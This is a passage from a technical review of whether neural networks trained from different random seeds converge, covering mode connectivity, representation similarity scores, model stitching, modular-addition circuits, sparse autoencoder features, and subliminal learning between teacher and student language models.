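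Their own experiments partly support the strong version. Reordering two networks to match a third, unrelated one lowered the barrier between the two. The effect grew with width, so they conjecture that the strong version holds for wide enough networks. They also found that a single reordering lowers the barriers between two runs throughout training. But a reordering calculated from the initial weights didn't lower the barrier between the finished networks.

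### Very wide networks and other recent designs

Ito and colleagues (2025) found that the reordering isn't needed in wide enough networks. They averaged separately trained networks without reordering and measured how far accuracy fell, repeating each merge three times. For comparison, they also averaged the same kinds of network after weight matching.

| Network and dataset | Width | Fall in accuracy without reordering | Fall in accuracy with reordering |
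|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16× | 0.5 points | none |
| Simple network, clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 16× | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The merges varied a lot, so the two columns may not differ reliably. Still, weight matching didn't give a zero barrier here even at 32 times the usual width, so the result in *Git Re-Basin* may depend on details of the training. Sharma and colleagues mention layer normalisation, a standard stabilising step, as one such detail.

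Random reordering did no harm either, which suggests that the averaged networks don't work by lining up matching units. A small example shows what happens instead. Two networks each have two hidden units and output *x*, but network A uses only its first unit and network B only its second. Averaging them halves every weight. Each unit now contributes *x*/4, so the output is *x*/2, which is right except for its size. In general, Ito and colleagues found that the activations *a* at layer ℓ of an averaged wide network are close to

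a(average) = (1/2)^ℓ · ( a(A) + a(B) )

Both networks' computations run side by side without interfering, and the result behaves like an ensemble of the two. The shrinkage doesn't change which label gets the highest score, but it raises the loss. Multiplying the final scores by a suitable constant reduces the loss barrier to nearly zero. This arrangement depends on training leaving much of each weight matrix unused, which the *l*₂ penalty encourages. When Ito and colleagues weakened that penalty, the low-loss connection disappeared.

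A flat loss along the line between two wide networks may therefore mean only that there was room for both computations. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, searched for reorderings of the neurons that keep the two computations apart, which lets the method work in narrower networks. They also merged two networks trained on different data, one on handwritten digits and the other on clothing, by adding their weights. The merged network's output was roughly the sum of the two originals' outputs. The originals had learned different functions, so being able to merge two wide networks is weak evidence that they learned the same one.

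Other recent work tests whether numbering is the problem by making the units distinguishable. One way is to fix some of each unit's weights at random values that are the same in every run, so that swapping two units changes the function. Separately trained networks can then be averaged directly in only some of these designs, so making the units distinguishable is not always enough. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inputs to a layer usually vary in far fewer ways than their number of entries would allow, so a unit that doesn't receive one pixel can often recover its value from neighbouring pixels. Two units with different fixed weights may therefore still be able to do each other's jobs on real data. Separate runs give the same jobs to the same units only if swapping them would require much larger weights, since training tends to keep weights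 small.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, extended the reordering approach to networks that contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each expert contributes. Such a network's output stays the same if its experts are reordered along with their gate weights, or if the same amount is added to every expert's gate score. Tran and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, two such networks that compute the same function can differ in their gates or expert order only in these two ways. The proof doesn't cover differences inside the experts. After matching up the experts, the researchers found low-loss lines between separately trained networks for several kinds of gate and on datasets of different sizes.

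### Barriers between models that generalise differently

A loss barrier between two fine-tuned language models can reveal a difference that the standard test misses. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found that when there was a barrier on the straight line between two of McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models, the two usually treated word order differently. All these models started from the same BERT weights, so differently numbered units are unlikely to explain the barriers. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, in which models without a linear connection relied on different attributes of their inputs.

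Juneja and colleagues didn't find the same separation in RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer initial training on more data. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI safety research site AI Alignment Forum, suggests that longer initial training makes one set of features stand out, so every fine-tuning run uses them. If so, the outcome of fine-tuning would depend more on the seed for models that stop well short of their lowest loss, as the post assumed the largest language models of its time did. This is a guess from results on small models. The post's author wrote it in about two hours and says that experiments could test it.

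### Connected solutions and repeatable training

Even if all the good solutions form one region, runs can still finish at points in it that give different answers, as the networks along the paths of Garipov and colleagues do. Similarly, a torpedo that always reached the same coast, but could land anywhere along hundreds of miles of it, would be plastic with respect to the coast but not to any particular harbour.

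Separately trained networks can also compute the same function when no low-loss path connects them. In the two-weight network, a run from (1, 0.5) ends on the positive half of the curve *uv* = 1, and a run from (−1, −0.5) ends on the negative half. No low-loss path joins the two halves, but both networks give the same output for every input.

Connectivity between good solutions, like equifinality in Beven's sense, describes the solutions and not the process that reaches them. Garipov and colleagues report that Akhilesh Gotmare and colleagues used their method to join networks trained with different batch sizes, step-size schedules and variants of gradient descent. The paths therefore look more like a general feature of these loss surfaces and are weaker evidence about any one training procedure. Straight low-loss paths are better evidence about training, because the hand-built pair in *Git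 Re-Basin* shows that good solutions aren't always joined by one. Even so, the networks compared must be too narrow for two different solutions to fit side by side, since that alone could produce a low barrier.

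## How similar the internal representations of separately trained networks are

Low-loss paths don't show whether two networks work alike inside, so researchers feed both the same inputs and compare their activations layer by layer.

### Choosing which differences to ignore

The order of a network's units is arbitrary, so two networks have no common coordinates. A comparison should ignore that order, but researchers disagree about which other differences it should ignore.

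Suppose a layer has two units, and in network A the first responds to an image's brightness and the second to its redness. Suppose also that brightness and redness vary equally and independently across the images. The other networks carry the same information in a different form, and the next layer could undo any of these changes with different weights.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Linear CKA with A |
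|---|---|---|---|
| B (reordered) | redness | brightness | 1 |
| C (rotated) | brightness + redness | brightness − redness | 1 |
| D (rescaled) | 5 × brightness | 5 × redness | 1 |
| E (stretched one way) | brightness | 3 × redness | 0.78 |

The last column is **linear centered kernel alignment**, or linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks. According to a survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), it is now one of the most widely used scores. The calculation has three steps:

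1. Record one layer's activations in each network for the same inputs, in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Subtract the average from each column. The results are X for one network and Y for the other.
2. Within each network, multiply the rows of every two inputs entry by entry and add up the products. The total is high when the network represents the two inputs in a similar way. This gives each network a table of similarities between inputs, in which the units no longer appear.
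3. Treat the two similarity tables as two long lists of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between them.

The same result comes from a shorter formula:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation, which includes reordering the units, and it ignores overall scale.

In the two-weight network, the hidden activations of the two finished runs were 2.06x and 1.20x. If S is the sum of the squared differences between the inputs and their average, the formula's numerator is (2.06 × 1.20 × S)² and its denominator is (2.06² × S) × (1.20² × S). These are equal, so the two runs score 1, the maximum. Any two nonzero values of *u* would give the same score, including the ones the runs started with, so the score isn't evidence that training made the runs more similar.

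CKA is sensitive to some changes that the next layer could undo, such as the stretching in Network E. Older scores based on **canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) ignore stretching. They look for weighted sums of one network's units that correlate as well as possible with weighted sums of the other's. Kornblith and colleagues rejected this approach because they proved that a score that ignores every reversible linear change gives every pair of layers the same value once the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the activations are varied enough. They also argued that the amount of stretching carries information, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and the strongest patterns of activation tend to agree between seeds. Even so, they call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it isn't clear which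 aspects of a representation a score should focus on.

### Matching units and layers between seeds

The strictest comparison is whether separately trained networks have the same individual units. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) uses its title for the case where such networks learn largely the same features. The researchers trained four image classifiers with the same AlexNet-based design on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. The classifiers' final accuracies were all between 58.65% and 58.84%.

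Researchers matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated best with it. Some matches were nearly perfect. Other units had no match with a correlation above 0.5, even though a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. These units made up 17% of the first layer and 92% of the fourth.

Li and colleagues then dropped one-to-one matching and predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that limited how many units each sum used. Reasonable predictions took an average of 4.7 of the 96 units in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second. Their explanation is that networks can cover the same range of patterns with different sets of units. For example, one might use six units for human faces and another five. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without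 the penalty, and they couldn't tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had failed.

If networks divide up shared patterns differently, a similarity score that ignores rotation should find more agreement than matching individual units does. Kornblith and colleagues tested this with whole layers. They trained ten 10-layer networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was in the same position. Guessing would be right about a tenth of the time.

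| Score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression (predicting one layer from the other) | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division that removes scale | 22.2% |
| CCA after dropping the weakest patterns (SVCCA) | 15.1% at best |
| CCA | 10.6% at best |

Earlier studies using other methods suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks have little in common. Measurements with centered kernel alignment (CKA) indicated that these layers are similar, largely because CKA gives more weight to strong patterns of activation, while canonical correlation analysis (CCA) counts faint ones equally.

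Kornblith and colleagues assumed that matching layers of separately trained networks are alike, and treated a score as faulty if it found no resemblance between them, so their test can't settle whether the networks are alike. A score can also pass without finding much resemblance, because layer 5 of one network only has to be more similar to layer 5 of the other than to the other layers. But matching 99.3% of layers correctly is far beyond chance, so matching layers must share something specific to their position. Trained networks also resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones, so part of the similarity comes from training.

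The part of their representations that separately trained networks share is fairly small. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, two networks shared about ten directions of activation, the same as the number of labels in CIFAR-10.

The scores don't always disagree this sharply. On Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, every score that Kornblith and colleagues tried matched layers much better than chance. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, and found that SVCCA and CKA both grouped them by architecture.

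### Very wide and very deep networks

Kornblith and colleagues found that as they made networks wider, the CKA between separate runs approached 1. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a case where larger networks were less similar across runs. They trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten seeds for each size. In small networks, the pattern of similarity between the layers of two seeds was much the same as the pattern among the layers of one network.

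In very wide or very deep networks, a long stretch of neighbouring layers, called a **block**, had nearly identical representations. A block appeared with every seed, but the representations inside it differed greatly from one seed to another. Layers outside the block were still somewhat similar across seeds. Whether a block appeared depended on the network's size relative to its data, since narrower networks also developed one when they had fewer training images. Kornblith's earlier networks may have been too small, relative to their data, to develop a block.

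Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of images that produced far larger activations than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. A plain blue image strongly activated the first network but not the second, and a plain white image did the reverse. The block disappeared in all three runs the researchers examined when they left the most extreme 10% of images out of the comparison, and in one of those runs leaving out 1% was enough.

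So a few images can determine a CKA score. If 10 of 1,000 images dominate the activations in one network and a different 10 dominate in the other, the score will be close to 0, even if both networks arrange the remaining 980 images identically.

Whether this counts as a failure to converge depends on how much the difference affects performance. The preference for blue or white seems to contribute little to the task. In the 2020 experiments, deleting layers from inside the block barely changed the accuracy. The seed's effect on the block also depends on the training method, much as its effect on the route did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced the block, and starting from a trained network made separate runs more alike.

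### Joining two networks together

Another way to compare two representations is to test whether one can replace the other. **Model stitching** connects the lower layers of network B, which are nearer the input, to the upper layers of network A through a simple layer that translates between them. The researcher trains only this stitching layer, on the original task. The stitching penalty is how much higher the stitched network's error is than network A's.

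In the two-weight network, feeding the first run's activation, 2.06x, into the second run's output weight, 0.83, gives 1.71x instead of x, a loss of about 0.50. A stitching layer that multiplies the activation by 0.58 turns it into 1.20x. The second run's output weight then gives about x, and the loss falls to nearly zero.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method, using classifiers similar to Li's. When Lenc and Vedaldi connected two networks without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%. They then added stitching layers at different depths to join two networks that had both trained on ImageNet. The upper network had an error of 43% on its own. Li's results for the same five layers are a useful comparison, although the two teams used different pairs of networks.

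| Layer | Units without a counterpart (Li and colleagues) | Error after stitching (Lenc and Vedaldi) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 43% |
| 2 | 37% | 46% |
| 3 | 63% | 46% |
| 4 | 92% | 46% |
| 5 | 75% | 50% |

At the fourth layer, almost no unit in one network has a good counterpart in the other, yet stitching the networks together there adds only three points of error. The networks seem to have learned largely interchangeable information and stored it in different units.

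Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched together pairs of networks trained from different random seeds, at various depths. They tested six designs on CIFAR-10, including ResNets of several sizes and a vision Transformer. The penalty was at most about 3 points of error, even though the CKA between some of the same layers was close to 0. The result also held when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images. As a control, they stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. The penalty was then high, especially at deeper layers, which shows that the stitching layer wasn't simply learning the task.

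Bansal and colleagues conjecture that almost all the solutions SGD reaches can be stitched to each other in this way, a property they call **stitching connectivity**. It resembles mode connectivity, but links two networks by a series of working hybrids, each taking one more layer from the other network, instead of by a path through weight space. Networks trained on partly random labels still had usable lower layers, but a network trained on entirely random labels did not. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that plain SGD doesn't repair the damage left by memorising random labels.

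They also used stitching to criticise CKA, which can fall because of differences that need not affect later layers. If network A in the first table gains 1,000 random units, each as active as the original two, its CKA with the original falls to about 0.04, but the next layer could give the new units zero weight. CKA can also miss differences that matter. Shuffling the pixels is a kind of rotation, so it leaves the score unchanged, but it destroys the spatial arrangement that an image network relies on.

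Stitching can also show which of two representations is better, because it tests one direction at a time. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, its accuracy improved. CKA gives the same value in both directions, so it could show only that the two representations differed.

Stitching can also work between layers that should be doing different jobs. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one small ResNet worked well when stitched into a much earlier position in another. They suspect that the stitching layer produces a representation that differs from the one the upper layers normally receive but still leads to the right answers. This is plausible for a late layer, which may already have nearly separated the ten labels, so that the stitching layer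 only has to map each label to some input that the upper layers classify correctly. A low penalty is therefore good evidence that one network's layers are useful to another, but weaker evidence that the two networks' representations are alike.

The penalty also depends on the test used to calculate it. On the standard test, it might be close to zero even between two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models that treat word order differently.

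Whether SGD reaches the same outcome from different seeds depends on what counts as the outcome. For every pair of seeds that Bansal and colleagues tried, SGD produced lower layers that the other run's upper layers could use, but it mostly did not produce the same units. Cifuentes (2026) writes in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* that most similarity measures find some convergence between models trained on similar tasks, though its extent remains unclear.

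### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. For language models, van der Wal and colleagues examined the representations of their fifty runs with **probes**, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. They tested for seven properties, including a word's part of speech, which earlier word a pronoun refers to, and the sentiment of a text. The probes gave similar results across the ten seeds of each model size, and van der Wal and colleagues concluded that the representations remain similar across seeds.

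This is indirect evidence. A probe shows that the information is present and how easy it is to extract, but two networks could arrange the same information differently and get the same probe score. The researchers also measured the angle between probe directions, but they compared successive checkpoints of one run, not different seeds. By the end of training, the angle had fallen to around 20 degrees, so each run was settling on an arrangement, but not necessarily the same one as the other runs.

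In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used CKA on language models with more varied starting points. They trained four copies of a model with 254 million weights, each on about 100 billion tokens of text. One copy started from random weights, and the others first had a short warm-up on bracket sequences, simple procedures such as sorting, or formal logical derivations. All four finished within 1% of each other in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with the loss.

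Although its perplexity was almost the same, the model that began with logic had a lower CKA with the ordinary model than the other two did, particularly in its middle layers. It also did better on a set of 17 simple language tasks, averaging 87.4% against the ordinary model's 77.3%. In this case, the effects of a different starting point on both representation and behaviour lasted through training. The size of the CKA gap is hard to judge, though, without knowing how far apart two ordinary runs with different seeds would be.

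## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features and algorithms

CKA and stitching compare whole layers, so they can show that two networks are similar without showing what either one computes. Researchers in **mechanistic interpretability** study the parts of trained networks to find out. They look for **features**, the properties of the input that a network's activations track, and for **circuits**, groups of units and connections that together do one recognisable job. Many of them hope for *universality*, meaning that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Without it, they would have to analyse each network from scratch, even if it differed from the last only in its random seed.

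### Addition on a clock

The most closely studied task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock with *n* hours, so that 9 + 7 = 4 on a 12-hour clock. The network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *n*. This is the task on which Hu and colleagues' networks took several routes to a low loss. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4 or that the task involves a circle.

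Small networks often learn this task by **grokking**. They memorise the training examples first, and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to get new pairs right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole method that such a network ends up with. It turns addition into rotation:

1. Each number gets a place on a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*n*, where the whole number *k* is the circle's **frequency**, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
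2. The network adds the two angles, using the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Every possible answer *c* gets the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the number 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The angles add up to 480°, which is the same as 120°, the position of 4.

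On a 59-hour clock, one circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.994. Adding the scores from several circles makes the gap much wider. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda's networks used between three and eight frequencies.

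Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing individual frequencies from the network. They also used the account to track the circuit through training, and found that the circuit grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs improves suddenly late in training, when the memorised part is removed.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can solve the same task in other ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small Transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. The first had ordinary **attention**, which calculates how much each input token should contribute. In the second, every token always contributed equally. The first used Nanda's method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The second also got every pair right, but used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

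The Pizza begins with the same circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. With w = 2π*k*/*n*, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 and 1 + 3 both give 4. The midpoint of 9 and 7 lies towards 8 o'clock and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, at opposite ends of the same line. The line a midpoint lies on therefore gives the sum, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

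The network has to treat the two ends of a line as the same, which requires an absolute value. Two hidden units can compute an absolute value, as in Draxler and colleagues' example. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs together, which ordinary attention can do.

The Pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite on the clock. The midpoint of 8 and 2, for example, is the centre of the clock, which lies on the line for every sum, so the network can't use it to identify the right one. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of pairs right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got all of them right.

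Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. The learned method switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. So the network's design mostly determines which method it learns. The seed may also matter, since Zhong and colleagues say that small changes to the starting weights can change the method.

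A larger share of their networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that answered every new pair correctly had clean circles in their stored numbers. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how these networks add. All of these networks give the same answers, but their methods vary a great deal.

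### One description for both

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, treating all the units with the same frequency as one group. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, more than 99% of the variation in the input to these units lay in a flat disc, the disc of midpoints that only the Pizza was supposed to have. They found the same disc in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock, as first described, doesn't arise in practice.

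Their explanation is that a typical unit in the first hidden layer receives a simple sum of two waves:

cos(2π*fa*/*n* + φ₁) + cos(2π*fb*/*n* + φ₂)

where *f* is the unit's frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that training sets. If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the group as a whole traces out the disc. If they are independent, it traces out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which records the positions of *a* and *b* separately. The torus did appear, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Flattening a torus in the right direction gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both as members of one family.

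They also compared where in the table of all pairs each unit responds most strongly. Networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention were about 0.02 apart, while both were about 0.1 from networks with no attention step. The 0.02 difference is small, but it was statistically significant because there were so many networks. These measurements also concern the first hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues found that later layers of deeper Transformers contain units that respond to the sum itself. They did not need to include such units in their description of networks without attention.

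McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract common description, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, a circle of frequency 3 has four distinct positions, and 0, 4 and 8 share one of them. A circle of frequency 4 has three positions, and 1, 4, 7 and 10 share one. If one unit responds to answers in the first set and another to answers in the second, 4 is the only answer both respond to.

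Because 59 is prime, no two numbers on a 59-hour clock share a position on a unit's circle. Each unit responds to a range of answers that are close together on its circle, and the overlap between several units' ranges identifies the right answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock, Pizza and plain networks across many training settings.

Modular addition provides much of the evidence for convergence here, but how much convergence researchers find depends on how they describe the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues described the steps of the calculation and found two or more methods, while McCracken and colleagues found a single template that leaves the steps open. A sufficiently general template will fit almost any working solution, so finding one is informative only if networks could have solved the task without it. They could have, at least by memorising the answer for each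 pair, as grokking networks do at first.

### Which frequencies a run ends up with

Even runs that share a template differ in their frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that almost any handful will do. If a network has *m* frequencies picked at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by at least a fraction δ of the top score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > ( 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 )

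For a modulus of 59, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives four frequencies. A modulus a hundred times larger needs eight. The number of frequencies in the trained networks grew similarly slowly. Because many small sets of frequencies work, the loss barely favours one over another, and the random initialization probably determines which set a network learns. Zhong and colleagues guess that the starting weights already favour certain circles.

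There are exceptions. On a 66-hour clock, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that divide the hours into exact groups, as 3 and 4 do on a 12-hour clock. Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trainable table of stored numbers learn every available frequency, so separate runs learn the same ones. Adding a layer or a trainable table cuts the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

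In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda looked for the same pattern in other groups. A group is a set of operations where doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, such as the turns of a clock hand or the ways of reordering five cards. The three researchers proposed one family of solutions for all groups, based on representing each operation as a matrix, and found that separately trained networks use different solutions from this family.

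The family itself is in dispute. Stander and colleagues trained networks to combine reorderings under identical conditions and found that the networks used a method that sorts the operations into sets, with no sign of the matrices. McCracken and colleagues believe their template covers this result too, but that is only a conjecture for groups other than these two extremes.

Multiplication on a clock is another case where an apparent difference came from the analysis. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it use nearly every frequency, unlike networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from measuring the networks with frequencies suited to addition. When measured with frequencies suited to multiplication, the networks use only a few, and they multiply by turning the problem into addition.

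A 7-hour clock shows how. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on a 7-hour clock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 and find the remainder after dividing by 7, a network can treat 2 and 6 as powers of 3, because 3² and 3³ leave remainders of 2 and 6. It adds the exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 12. The networks therefore use the circular method on both tasks, but for multiplication they apply it to the exponents instead of the numbers.

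*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to do the sums with pictures of numbers, also learned repeating waves and combined them with the same identities.

Networks can learn the same features but encode them differently. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues trained networks on clock addition, handwritten digits and a problem from the physics of magnets. For each task, they made some networks grok and others improve steadily. Both groups learned the same features, but their encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten.

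### Neurons and features in language models

Nobody can yet describe everything a language model does in the way that Nanda and colleagues described clock addition, so researchers compare smaller parts. The strictest test looks for individual units that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had applied it to image classifiers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied it to copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that were trained from different seeds, and found that only a small minority of the units recurred.

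A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so it is a poor candidate for a part that different networks share. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. These features, such as "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency", are often easier to name than units.

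Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the activations of a single language model, using the same data and changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. The results therefore show how repeatable the autoencoder method is, but are not direct evidence about language models trained from different seeds.

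An autoencoder's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired features across autoencoders with the same kind of matching that *Git Re-Basin* uses for units. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart's direction was within about 45 degrees of its own by two separate checks. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two with about 33,000 features on the smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. When they compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

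The overlap was lower for longer lists of features and higher after longer training. It was also higher with an older type of autoencoder, which encourages sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Earlier studies using that type and shorter lists had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2. Many of the unshared features had sensible descriptions, so they weren't just noise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model really has.

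Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features and a different random seed, on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features belonged either to a large group that reappeared almost every time or to a smaller group that almost never did. This is much more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, numbers of features and matching rules.

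Gerasimov and colleagues deleted stable or unstable features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Deleting stable features did far more harm, even when they deleted four times as many unstable ones to make up for those being active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features.

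The unstable features were partly repeatable as a group. They occupied a smaller region of activation space than the stable ones, and this region was nearly the same for every seed. Each autoencoder seems to learn different directions within it, much like the rotated Network C in the earlier table of representations, so matching features one by one does not detect the shared region.

An autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that gradient descent trains from a random start, so these studies are also seed experiments on the autoencoder. As usual, common features recur across runs and rare ones depend on the run. The studies also provide a baseline for using autoencoders to compare two language models. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share 30% of their features, then finding 30% in common between two models wouldn't show that the models differ.

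### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which they called **subliminal learning**. They gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to the animal and trained a student model on the lists. The student also began to prefer the same animal. The transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

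This seemed to be evidence about how similar separately trained networks are. The teacher's preference for owls must slightly change which numbers it writes, and the student must link that change back to owls. If only a student with the same starting weights as the teacher can make that link, it arises by chance in one training run.

A small example shows how a network's starting values can affect what it learns. Suppose a teacher network has one trainable weight *u* and two outputs, a task output *uv* and an extra output *ug*, where *v* and *g* are fixed. It starts with *u* = 0.5, *v* = 1 and *g* = 2. Training on the task, whose target output is 1, raises *u* to 1 and the extra output to 2. A student with the same starting values trains only to copy the extra output. This also raises its *u* to 1, so its task output becomes 1 even though it was never trained on the task. A student that started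 with *g* = −2 would have to lower *u* to −1 to copy the same extra output, and its task output would become −1.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start with and θ_T the teacher's weights after a small amount of training. When the student takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any input, its weights change by about

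η · JᵀJ (θ_T − θ₀)

where η is the step size and *J* is the table of how much each output changes with each weight. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change, θ_T − θ₀, gives η‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

The argument requires the two models' weights to be close together, because it treats changes in the outputs as proportional to changes in the weights. It shows that starting from the same weights is enough for some transfer, but not that transfer requires it.

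Some later papers nonetheless treat a shared start as necessary. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that read handwritten digits, where, much as in the example above, a student copies extra outputs that the teacher wasn't trained on. It calls shared starting weights a strict prerequisite in this setting. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that language models also need a shared start, because the links between animals and numbers are meaningless accidents of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. This supports the idea that accidental links can carry a trait, but they didn't test whether models with different starts share any links.

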